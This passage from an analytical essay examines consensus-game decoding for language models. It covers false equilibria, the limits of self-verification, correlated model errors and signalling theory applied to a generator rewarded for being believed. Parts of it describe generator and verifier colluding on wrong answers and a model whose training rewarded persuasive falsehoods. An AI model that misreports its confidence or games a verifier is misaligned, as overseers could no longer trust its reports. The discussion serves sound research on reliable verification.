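At λ = 0.1, the false equilibrium carries slightly more information about the label than the truthful one does. The generator's initial policy already leaned toward the false equilibrium, so it can move further in that direction for the same penalty. How well the verifier recovers the label from the answer therefore doesn't show which equilibrium is truthful.

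*Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* uses the term "collusion" for both players reinforcing a wrong answer. It follows Zhang and colleagues in requiring a minimum gap between each player's "correct" and "incorrect" probabilities. This requirement rules out pooling but not the false equilibrium here, where the gap is 0.99 for the generator and 0.97 for the verifier.

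### Which one the players reach

There is also a third equilibrium at λ = 0.1, with g ≈ 0.418 and d ≈ 0.508. It is unstable, so small departures from it grow.

In this example the players end up on the truthful side because their initial opinions remain as a term in every update. Starting near that side matters less, since the first update erases most of their starting position. With η = 0.1, the denominator in round one is 10.1, and the policies jump to g ≈ 0.504 and d ≈ 0.500.

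We can work out where the updates lead by comparing this run with a mirror run that starts with g = 0.3 and d = 0.6, which are 1 − 0.7 and 1 − 0.4. Because the rules are symmetrical, in every round the mirror run's g equals one minus the original run's d, and its d equals one minus the original run's g. The original run starts with a higher g and a higher d, and both stay higher because raising either player's number never lowers the other's. Its g therefore stays above 1 − d, which means g + d stays above 1. Of the three equilibria, only the truthful one has a sum above 1, so the updates must settle there if they settle at all.

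If the generator starts at 0.2 instead of 0.4 and the verifier still starts at 0.7, the sum starts at 0.9 and stays below 1. The only equilibrium with a sum below 1 is g ≈ 0.002 and d ≈ 0.016. There, the two players coordinate almost perfectly, but the verifier labels answers wrongly 98% of the time, up from 30% at the start.

In both cases, the less confident player ends up agreeing with the more confident one. The verifier's initial log-odds of 0.847 outweigh the generator's when those are −0.405, but not when they are −1.386. The updates depend only on confidence, so a generator that is confidently wrong can override a verifier that is right but only mildly confident. If both players initially favor the wrong answer, the game makes them more confident in it.

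### Agreement against closeness

A larger λ can remove the false equilibrium. A change in d changes the log-odds of g by 1/λ times as much, and a probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds. So g changes by at most 1/(4λ) times the change in d, and the same bound holds for the effect of g on d. Updating g from d and then d from g therefore multiplies any difference between two values of d by at most 1/(16λ²), which is below 1 when λ is above 0.25. There can then be only one equilibrium, because the updates would have to leave two equilibria where they were while also bringing them closer together.

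The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. With these starting values, the false equilibrium has already disappeared at λ = 0.2. The remaining equilibrium is truthful, though the verifier now misreads the label about one time in five. If both players had started at exactly 0.5, there would be more than one equilibrium at any λ below 0.25.

At λ = 0.5 the equilibrium is unique, but the generator's answer carries almost no information. The equations give −0.405 + 0.398 = −0.007 for the generator and 0.847 − 0.004 = 0.843 for the verifier, or g ≈ 0.498 and d ≈ 0.699. The verifier has hardly moved, but the generator now gives either answer about equally often whatever its label, so the 0.03 bits it started with have almost disappeared. Neither has any reason to change, yet they still disagree, as they did before the game. Ranking by the verifier's probabilities puts the true answer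 first, while ranking by the generator's puts the false answer first by a very small margin.

So λ sets the trade-off between agreement and closeness to the initial policies. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) proves a version of this for general coordination games. The best equilibria of the penalised game are approximate equilibria of the original game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to λ, and the form of the penalty determines which original equilibria they are near. A small penalty can therefore select among codes without much loss of agreement, but in the consensus game that penalty is based on the model's initial policies and uses no ground-truth labels.

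### Does the procedure settle?

Jacob and colleagues state that they give no formal guarantee that the policies converge to an equilibrium, but they have weaker results.

The first concerns regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over all rounds by using the best single fixed policy against the same opponent. In piKL, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so average regret tends to zero. The players' joint play, averaged over the rounds, therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy.

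That is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In the game without penalties, the players could use the truthful code in half the rounds and the "Nairobi" code in the other half, always switching together. They would win every round and have no regret. But each player's average policy would be an even split, so reading the answer off those averages would reveal nothing.

Another result shows that a player's average policy can diverge from its initial policy by at most about 1/λ, which is 10 at the paper's setting. This limit excludes nothing in the two-candidate example. A generator that starts with probability 0.4 on the true answer can diverge by at most 0.92, even if it becomes certain of that answer, and the verifier can diverge by at most 1.20. The false equilibrium is well within the limit, so the property that Jacob and colleagues call "regularization toward reasonableness" does not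 by itself exclude it.

The Diplomacy paper proves that piKL's average policies approximate a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The proof doesn't cover the consensus game, because its players gain and lose together.

For that case, Jacob and colleagues appeal to the theory of potential games, in which a single function, the potential, rises whenever a player improves their own payoff. Here the potential is the shared payoff minus all the penalties. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) shows that in potential games, a standard learning method called mirror descent gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². "Within ε" means that neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

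The result requires a suitable function for measuring distance between policies and a small enough learning rate, since large rates can produce chaotic behaviour. An earlier version of the consensus-game paper noted that slightly altering the penalty would meet the required smoothness condition, but the researchers left it unchanged because the method converged well in practice.

Later work has both strengthened and limited this picture. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) analyses players who, as here, pay a Kullback–Leibler penalty for leaving a reference policy, although its update also penalises moving away from the previous round's policy instead of averaging over all earlier rounds. By contrast, *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that a broad family of learning rules can take exponentially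 many rounds or more to converge in some potential games. Those are worst cases, and a question with four options is a small game, but Zhang and colleagues show one multiple-choice example in which equilibrium-ranking kept fluctuating and took about 3,000 rounds to reach consensus.

None of these guarantees specifies which equilibrium the players reach. In the example at λ = 0.1, the potential is about 0.75 at the truthful equilibrium and 0.66 at the false one. Both are local maxima, so players who reach the false equilibrium stay there. Other game-based decoders have the same problem. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) describes a method that treats the positions in a text as players and revises the words until no position can improve. The equilibrium it reaches and the quality of the answer both depend on the partly filled text it starts from.

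### Whose common interest is it?

Jacob and colleagues gave the generator and verifier in this game identical payoffs. They assumed these payoffs rather than inferring them from what the model was trained to do, so equilibrium-ranking could be run in the same way on a model whose training had rewarded persuasive errors.

Such a model's habits would enter the game through G₁ and V₁ along with everything else. If it had learned to prefer a pleasing falsehood in both roles, both players would favour that answer from the start and quickly agree on it. Signals can be useful in Lewis's games because the players share an interest in choosing the right act for the state of the world, whereas the players here share an interest only in recovering the outcome of a coin toss.

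## How much does a model's own check reveal, and does solving the game add to it?

In the consensus game, the players reach the truthful equilibrium only if the model's initial policies already lean towards it. The procedure's value therefore depends on how much those policies reveal about correctness, which researchers can measure by comparing the model's verdicts with ground-truth labels.

### The ceiling on a self-check

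A signal cannot carry what the sender does not know. A verifier that shares the generator's weights has no other source to consult, so a second query can only bring out knowledge that the first one failed to use. Information theory makes this precise with the data-processing inequality. Let X be the unknown fact, Y the evidence, and f(Y) the result of any calculation on the evidence. Then

I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

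A calculation can lose information about the world but can't add any. In a self-check, X is whether the answer is right, and Y is everything the verifier can use: the question, the proposed answer and whatever the model's weights retain from training.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-checking can still help because the gain is computational. A model may contain knowledge that is hard to reach by generating. Finding its single most probable answer can be intractable when answers are long, but it can easily compute the probability of an answer already written. They drew 50 answers per question from each of seven models and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely next token at every step. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021)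 makes a similar point about BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT's internal representation of a sentence holds no more information than the sentence itself, but other programs can do much more with the representation.

The limit on what a check can reveal is higher for some questions than for others. Whether 391 is prime follows from the number itself (it isn't, because 17 × 23 = 391), so only a lack of computation can keep a verifier from a perfect verdict. An obscure person's birthplace can't be worked out from the question, and if training left no trace of it in the weights, no amount of checking will recover it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same distinction. More search can uncover what fixed data already imply, but new information has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification.

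### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a generator gets 70% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 63 right ones and 15 wrong ones, and rejects 7 right ones and 15 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right with probability 63/78, or 81%, and a rejected one with probability 7/22, or 32%.

Before the check, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.88 bits, which is the most information any verdict could carry here. After it, 0.71 bits of uncertainty remain about an accepted answer and 0.90 bits about a rejected one. The average is 0.78 × 0.71 + 0.22 × 0.90, or 0.75 bits, so the verdict carries 0.13 bits of information.

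Now suppose the verifier also accepts 90% of the wrong answers. Accepted and rejected answers are then equally likely to be right, at 70%, so the verdict carries no information, even though it matches the truth for 66 answers out of 100. The verdict is informative only if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at different rates.

The same calculation works for real models. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to hard mathematics problems. They judged 58% of the steps correct, so a perfect verdict on a step would carry 0.98 bits of information. For each verifier, the benchmark reports two kinds of average, both combining its accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect steps. The acceptance rates below are calculated from those averages.

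| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 0.04 |

All three verifiers accept most of the correct steps and differ mainly in how many wrong ones they accept. The other models in the benchmark follow the same pattern, with the weakest accepting almost every step. Each verifier judged steps from all three generators, so these figures describe checking in general, not only self-checking.

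When the three generators checked their own solutions, they labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right as generators. This is a gain, but a modest test, because a verifier that accepted every step would match the generator's share of correct steps. To exceed that share, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

### Does the second query add anything to the first?

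Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can sometimes judge their own answers usefully, and in 2023 Li and colleagues measured how often a model's generator and validator agree. But a model already assigns a probability to any answer it gives, and a self-check requires an extra query, so the check should provide information that this probability doesn't.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared two scores on small open models. The first was the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted for its length. The second was the probability of "True" when another prompt asked whether that answer was correct. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common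 misconceptions.

| Model and test | Answer probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

On the science questions, Qwen-7B's self-check revealed knowledge that barely showed in its answer probabilities. The advantage was much smaller on questions about misconceptions, and it disappeared for two of the models. Changing the wording of the verification prompt raised another small model, Qwen-1.5B, from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA. A simpler score, the answer's total log-probability without the length adjustment, was often the better practical choice.

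TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is informative because it is so far below chance. Someone who read its "True" as "False" would rank the answers correctly 63.7% of the time, better than the answer probability does. But as with Sally's reversed language, the user has to know to reverse the verdicts, and finding that out takes ground-truth labels.

### Checking its own answers or another model's

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 open models and nine tests. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the worked example above, verifier gain is 81 − 70 = 11 points. It predicted fairly well how much accuracy would rise if the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

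Self-checks brought the smallest gains, and checks by models from a different family brought the largest. More accurate models accepted their own wrong answers more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often. A model also accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more similar.

Part of the explanation may be that strong reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Once a model has corrected the mistakes it can recognise, most of the remaining ones are beyond its ability to detect, so querying it a second time reveals fewer errors.

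Gains also varied with the task. They were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for tests of knowledge, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. This fits the ceiling argument, since a completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking a claim about chemistry usually takes outside knowledge.

### Favouritism or shared belief

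A model might accept its own mistakes because it is biased toward its own output, or because it repeats the same error when checking. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on this from six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

The researchers then showed each model the same wrong answers from all six models, without saying which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

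That could happen without favouritism, because a verifier that would make the same mistake itself may accept it whoever wrote the answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model the same question again, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) is further evidence against the idea that models generally favour their own text. It tested whether four models resist a correction to their own draft more than a fresh model does, when a program has verified that the correction is right. They showed little or no extra resistance. Earlier studies found the clearest favouritism when models scored the quality of free-form writing, where there may be no correct answer to override a preference.

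*Hard2Verify* contains a similar warning against reading too much into a failed self-check. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may be due to errors that are hard to spot rather than to bias.

Hiding who wrote an answer can remove favouritism, but it doesn't fix mistakes that the generator and verifier share. These mistakes do more damage when a verdict guides the next attempt. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which the model revised its answer after each verdict. Of the answers that started out wrong, 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had been accepted, depending on the dataset, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected.

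### A second model is only partly independent

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

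In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract models that have little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore argues for comparing raw agreement with how tempting each wrong option is. For hard science questions that at least one of two models got wrong, it counts how often both gave the same wrong answer. Across four pairs of models, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465, so a second opinion can be much more useful from one model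 than from another.

### A better question to the same model

The same model can give a more informative verdict if the second query is narrower. Jin and colleagues had a model answer an image question afresh and, if the new answer differed from the old one, turned the disagreement into a small visual test. In a fresh query, the same model then described what the image showed on that point, without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The test is far from reliable, but it overturned wrong answers about twice as often as right ones. Replacing the image with a similar one did not distinguish the two, since 66.4% of wrongly accepted answers survived the swap, as did 70.4% of rightly accepted ones.

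Comparing solutions also helps a model check its own work. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models score their own solutions to coding and mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Models that scored each solution alone often rated plausible wrong ones too highly. When they scored two solutions side by side, the final choice was right up to 10% more often. Sixteen solutions make 120 possible pairs, but the method can work with 32 comparisons by concentrating on solutions with close scores. A lenient verifier can't rank both solutions in a pair first, but ranking one above the other doesn't show that either is right.

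Equilibrium-ranking compares the candidates with each other before the game begins, because it normalises the verifier's scores across them. Any test of the game therefore has to separate the game's effect from the effect of normalising.

### What equilibrium-ranking added

Jacob and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, open models that Meta released in 2023. The table below shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The plain generator picks the candidate with the highest raw probability, and the two normalised policies are the starting points of the game. The last column shows the results of ranking candidates by the final generator and by the final verifier.

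| Test and model | Plain generator | Normalised generator | Normalised verifier | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.7 / 58.3 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.1 / 62.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 / 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 44.9 / 45.1 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 / 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 / 61.1 |

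RACE-High tests reading comprehension with questions from school English exams, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and HHH tests whether a model can pick the more helpful, honest and harmless reply.

On ARC-Challenge, the 7B model's score rose from 47.3 to 58.7. Normalising the generator accounts for 9.2 points of that gain and the game for 2.2. Jacob and colleagues point out that the 7B model beat the published scores of LLaMA-65B (56.0) and PaLM-540B (53.0), but the normalised generator also beat both without the game.

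The final verifier beat the better of the two normalised policies in ten of the twelve combinations of model and multiple-choice test, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. It lost by 0.5 points on MMLU with the 7B model and by 8.1 points on HHH with the 13B model.

The game is more useful than those ten gains suggest, because a user without labelled answers would not know which starting policy to trust. The generator was better on ARC-Challenge and the verifier on MMLU. The game usually outperformed both, and it did not require knowing which was better.

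But multiplying the two normalised scores might have done the same. In the two-answer example of the previous section, with λ = 0.1, the players always moved towards the answer with the larger product. In the first case the products were 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the true answer and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the false one, and the players settled on the true one. When the generator started at 0.2 for the true answer, the products were 0.14 and 0.24, and they settled on the false one. A single multiplication would have picked the same answers as the 5,000 rounds. Jacob and colleagues did test a product of the two scores, which reached only 47.4 on ARC-Challenge with the 7B model, but none of their baselines used the product of the normalised scores. The last few points could therefore come from the game or simply from combining the two scores.

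On HHH, the 13B model's equilibrium did worse than its verifier alone. The normalised verifier scored 69.2 and the normalised generator 57.9, while the equilibrium scored 61.1, closer to the generator. This would be expected if the generator was confidently wrong on many questions, since the equilibrium tends to favour the more confident player. Jacob and colleagues reached 70.6 by setting λ to 0.01 for the generator, so that it could move easily from its initial policy, and to 1.0 for the verifier, to hold it near its own. That is 1.4 points above the verifier alone, or about three questions on a test of 200, and finding out that these settings work better requires labelled answers.

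The game made little difference when the model had to write its own candidate answers. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 13B model solved 14.9% of problems by choosing the most likely token at each step. A majority vote over 20 sampled solutions raised this to 22.5%, and ranking by the final verifier gave 23.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. With the 7B model, the majority vote gave 14.7% and the final verifier 15.1%. On TruthfulQA, the final generator's ranking improved the 13B model's score from 33.1% to 39.8%, but the normalised verifier had already reached 39.1% before the game.

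Small gains should also be treated with caution, because differences in implementation can be larger. On the easier ARC questions, the 7B model scored 71.6 at equilibrium, against 68.2 for the plain generator as Jacob and colleagues ran it. Meta's published score for plain ranking with the same model was 72.8, so the two implementations of plain ranking differed by 4.6 points, more than the 3.4 points gained at equilibrium.

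### The Bayesian decoding game

Zhang and colleagues' Bayesian decoding game keeps the two players but changes what they have to agree on. Each player ranks the candidates by score, and both earn 1 if the rankings match exactly. Every possible ranking is then an equilibrium, so a question with n candidates has n! equilibria. With four candidates, only six of the 24 equilibria put the true answer first.

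To choose among them, Zhang and colleagues subtract from the payoff the largest difference between the two players' scores for any candidate. This rewards the players for giving similar scores as well as for ranking the candidates in the same order, but the payoff still doesn't use ground-truth labels. Their requirement that the two labels produce different behaviour rules out pooling, but the players can still agree on a false answer.

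Each player also responds to the other's latest policy instead of the average of all earlier ones, and starts each update from its own latest policy instead of its initial one. The initial policy still matters because it sets the direction of the early rounds, but its direct weight shrinks towards zero over time. On the question where equilibrium-ranking needed about 3,000 rounds, this method settled within about 100.

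They tested the same two LLaMA models, whose generator and verifier initially picked different answers on 59.7% of questions. The Bayesian decoding game beat equilibrium-ranking in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons, by 1.1 points on average over all eight. It did best on the easier ARC questions with the 7B model, scoring 75.3 against 71.5. The exception was RACE-High with the 13B model, where it scored 60.3 against 62.8. On MMLU with the 7B model it scored 40.5, almost the same as the normalised verifier's 40.4 before any game.

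### Wasserstein equilibrium decoding

The Bayesian decoding game continues until the generator and verifier rank the candidates in the same order, which works badly when candidates can mean the same thing. If the generator ranks "liver" above "hepatic region" and the verifier does the opposite, the game treats this as a disagreement and continues. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* adapts the game to open questions about medical images by changing the stopping rule.

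The new rule uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance in meaning it travels. Moving probability from "liver" to "hepatic region" takes almost no work, while moving it to "spleen" takes much more. The game stops once the distance is small enough relative to how clearly the verifier separates "correct" from "incorrect". This rule reduced the average number of rounds from 25 to about 20, with about the same accuracy.

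The paper tests five vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of medical questions. In the table, "greedy" means taking the most likely token at each step, and "verifier alone" means picking the candidate that the verifier rated highest before the game. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged right, first for radiology images and then for pathology images.

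| Model | Greedy | Verifier alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.5 / 5.0 | 35.7 / 6.6 | 37.0 / 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.5 / 8.0 | 40.9 / 13.3 | 40.3 / 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 / 11.0 | 39.8 / 11.9 | 39.3 / 12.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0 / 18.9 | 40.8 / 23.0 | 42.3 / 23.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0 / 23.9 | 54.8 / 24.8 | 56.7 / 25.9 |

The game beat greedy decoding in nine of the ten comparisons, but the verifier alone achieved much of that gain. On average, the game scored 0.7 points higher than the verifier alone on radiology and 0.1 higher on pathology, though with the 4B Qwen model it scored lower on both. The paper's significance tests compare the game with greedy decoding, so they don't show whether these smaller differences are real.

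The setup may explain why the game added so little. According to the paper, the generator's initial score for a candidate is the model's probability of the word "correct" after a prompt that presents the candidate and asks whether it is right. The verifier's initial score comes from the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" given the same question and candidate. The two players therefore start with nearly the same measurement, scaled in two ways. In the original consensus game, by contrast, the generator's score measured how likely the model was to produce the answer.

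None of these three papers tests the game on a frontier model. Jacob and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, and the medical study used more recent models of similar or smaller size. Within the Qwen family, the game scored 3.5 points above greedy decoding on radiology at 2B and 3.8 above at 4B, but 1.2 below at 8B. Lu and colleagues also found that strong reasoning models gain least from checking themselves. Together, these results suggest that a current frontier model would gain little from the game, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence.

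## What happens to the message when the generator wants to be believed whatever the truth?

A designer could reward the generator each time the verifier accepts its answer, right or wrong. If the generator can then send any message without penalty and the verifier has no other evidence, the message stops affecting the verdict. This problem can't arise in the consensus game, because both players are rewarded for the same thing.

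Farrell and Rabin give a second version of their example, in which Sally wants Rayco to believe her ability is high whether or not it is. The demanding job now pays better and her performance is hard to monitor, so a less able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Rayco's payoffs are unchanged. Sally would now say "my ability is high" whatever her ability, so Rayco has no reason to believe her.

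### Why free talk fails

Suppose the generator has an answer that is either right or wrong, and can attach any message to it, such as "I am certain" or "this may be wrong". Let a(m) be the probability that the verifier accepts the answer after message m. Acceptance is worth A₁ to the generator if the answer is right and A₂ if it is wrong, and both numbers are positive. Rejection is worth nothing. The message m is then worth

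A₁ · a(m) if the answer is right, and A₂ · a(m) if it is wrong.

Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which message has the largest a(m), so the same messages are best in both states. In equilibrium the generator sends only those. Every message the verifier receives therefore leads to the same probability of acceptance, whether or not the answer is right.

The proof works for any number of messages and for generators that choose at random. It doesn't require the generator to know whether its answer is right, since knowing wouldn't change what it sends.

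A message can still carry information that the verifier doesn't use. Suppose 70% of answers are right and the verifier accepts anything with at least an even chance of being right. The generator sends the message "certain" with 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and "fairly sure" with the rest. Answers sent with "certain" are then right 78% of the time, and those sent with "fairly sure" 61% of the time. The message carries about 0.02 bits of information about correctness, but the verifier accepts the answer either way. If the verifier became stricter and rejected the "fairly sure" answers, the generator would stop sending that message.

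The same argument applies when the answer itself is the message. If the verifier accepts "Honolulu" more often than "Nairobi" as Obama's birthplace, a generator rewarded only for acceptance answers "Honolulu" whatever information it has. The answer is correct, but the generator gives it only because the verifier already favoured it, so it gives the verifier no new information.

The proof also assumes that the generator can't commit to a signalling rule in advance. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) studies senders who can, a setting known as Bayesian persuasion. Suppose only 40 of every 100 answers are right, so the verifier would reject them all. The generator publicly commits to flagging all 40 right answers and 40 of the 60 wrong ones. A flagged answer then has an even chance of being right, which is just enough for the verifier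 to accept it, and the flag carries 0.17 bits of information about correctness. Without the commitment, the generator would also flag the other 20 wrong answers, and the verifier would reject everything again.

A model with fixed weights is a little like a committed sender, because a user can measure how often its flagged answers are right. Training it further on whether its answers are accepted would remove that assurance.

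### How much agreement is enough

The players don't need equal payoffs to communicate. Let acceptance pay the generator A, and let an accepted wrong answer cost it L.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | 0 |
| Answer is wrong | A − L | 0 |

Suppose the verifier accepts when the generator reports "right" and rejects when it reports "wrong". If the answer is right, the generator gets A for honesty and 0 for lying. If the answer is wrong, the generator gets 0 for honesty and A − L for lying. So honest reporting is an equilibrium whenever L is at least A, provided the verifier does better by accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

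At that point both players do better if wrong answers are rejected, and they don't need to agree on anything else. The verifier might lose 100 from an accepted wrong answer while the generator loses 0.01 on balance. The generator's loss can come from its own aims or from a penalty that a designer imposes after a check.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. When A = 1, no message can guide the verifier at L = 0.99, but at L = 1.01 the message can reveal everything the generator knows. Pooling is still an equilibrium there, too.

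This threshold applies when the generator has full information about whether its answer is correct. Suppose instead that its information gives only a probability q that the answer is correct. Acceptance is then worth A − (1 − q)L on average, so the generator gains from acceptance whenever q is above 1 − A/L. If L equals A, this holds for every positive q, and honest reporting fails again.

If L is twice A, the generator does better with acceptance than rejection when q is above 0.5. If q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, answers above that threshold are right 75% of the time. A verifier that requires a two-thirds chance of being right will accept them all, although it would do better if it could exclude those with q between 0.5 and 0.67. A verifier that requires 80% will reject them all, and no message can change its decision. So when the generator is uncertain, its messages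 can guide the verifier only if the two have roughly similar thresholds for acceptance.

### A small bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who wants to exaggerate only somewhat. In the standard example, the state ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the receiver picks a number a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)², which is highest when a equals the state. The sender's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², which is highest when a exceeds the state by a fixed amount b, the bias. One could read ω as the chance that an answer is right and a as the trust the verifier places in it.

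The sender can't reveal the state exactly in equilibrium. If the receiver took reports at face value, the sender would report the state plus b. As Farrell and Rabin point out, a receiver who discounts every report by some amount c only leads the sender to add b + c. But if there are just a few messages, each covering a range of states, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to be worth making.

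Every equilibrium therefore divides the states into intervals, and the message in effect reveals only which interval the state is in. The receiver's best reply is the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary t between two neighbouring intervals, the sender must be indifferent between their midpoints, or it would misreport states near the boundary. Its ideal act there, t + b, must lie halfway between them. If the intervals have lengths ℓⱼ and ℓⱼ₊₁, the midpoints are t − ℓⱼ/2 and t + ℓⱼ₊₁/2, which gives

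ℓⱼ₊₁ = ℓⱼ + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so messages about high states are vaguer. Since N intervals have to fill the range from 0 to 1, the first has length

ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N.

This must be positive, which limits N. The largest possible number of intervals is

N = ⌈ −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b) ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals and a bias of 0.08 allows three. From 0.25 upwards there is only one, which is pooling.

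At b = 0.12, the message can distinguish two intervals of states, of lengths 0.26 and 0.74, and so carry 0.83 bits. The receiver replies with 0.13 to a report of the lower interval and 0.63 to a report of the upper one. A sender in state 0.20 wants a reply of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it truthfully reports the lower interval.

Vagueness leaves both players worse off than full revelation would. The receiver's average squared error is 0.035, compared with 0 under full revelation and 0.083 under pooling. The sender's average loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 under full revelation and 0.098 under pooling. The sender would therefore also prefer full revelation on average, but it would exaggerate its exact reports once the receiver trusted them. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most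 intervals. If they play that equilibrium, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

Communication survives here because the sender in a low state doesn't want the highest act. The generator in the binary game always does.

### Measuring common interest

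Crawford and Sobel's bias is a single number, but the players' preferences in most games can't be summarized so simply. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, used a cruder measure, C, that works for any payoffs. C is the share of pairs of acts that both players rank the same way in a given state, averaged over all states. It is 1 if the players rank all acts alike in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed.

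The study used games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. That makes nine pairs, so C has ten possible values. For each value, it generated 1,500 games with random whole-number payoffs from 0 to 99. It then used a computer search to find Nash equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. This test is stricter than checking whether the signals are informative, because it excludes signals that the receiver ignores. The search can miss equilibria, so the true numbers may be higher.

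The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. It didn't reach 100% even at C = 1, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state, so the receiver doesn't need a signal.

More surprisingly, a few games had informative equilibria at C = 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez built a simple example, shown here with the sender's payoff first in each cell.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
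|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
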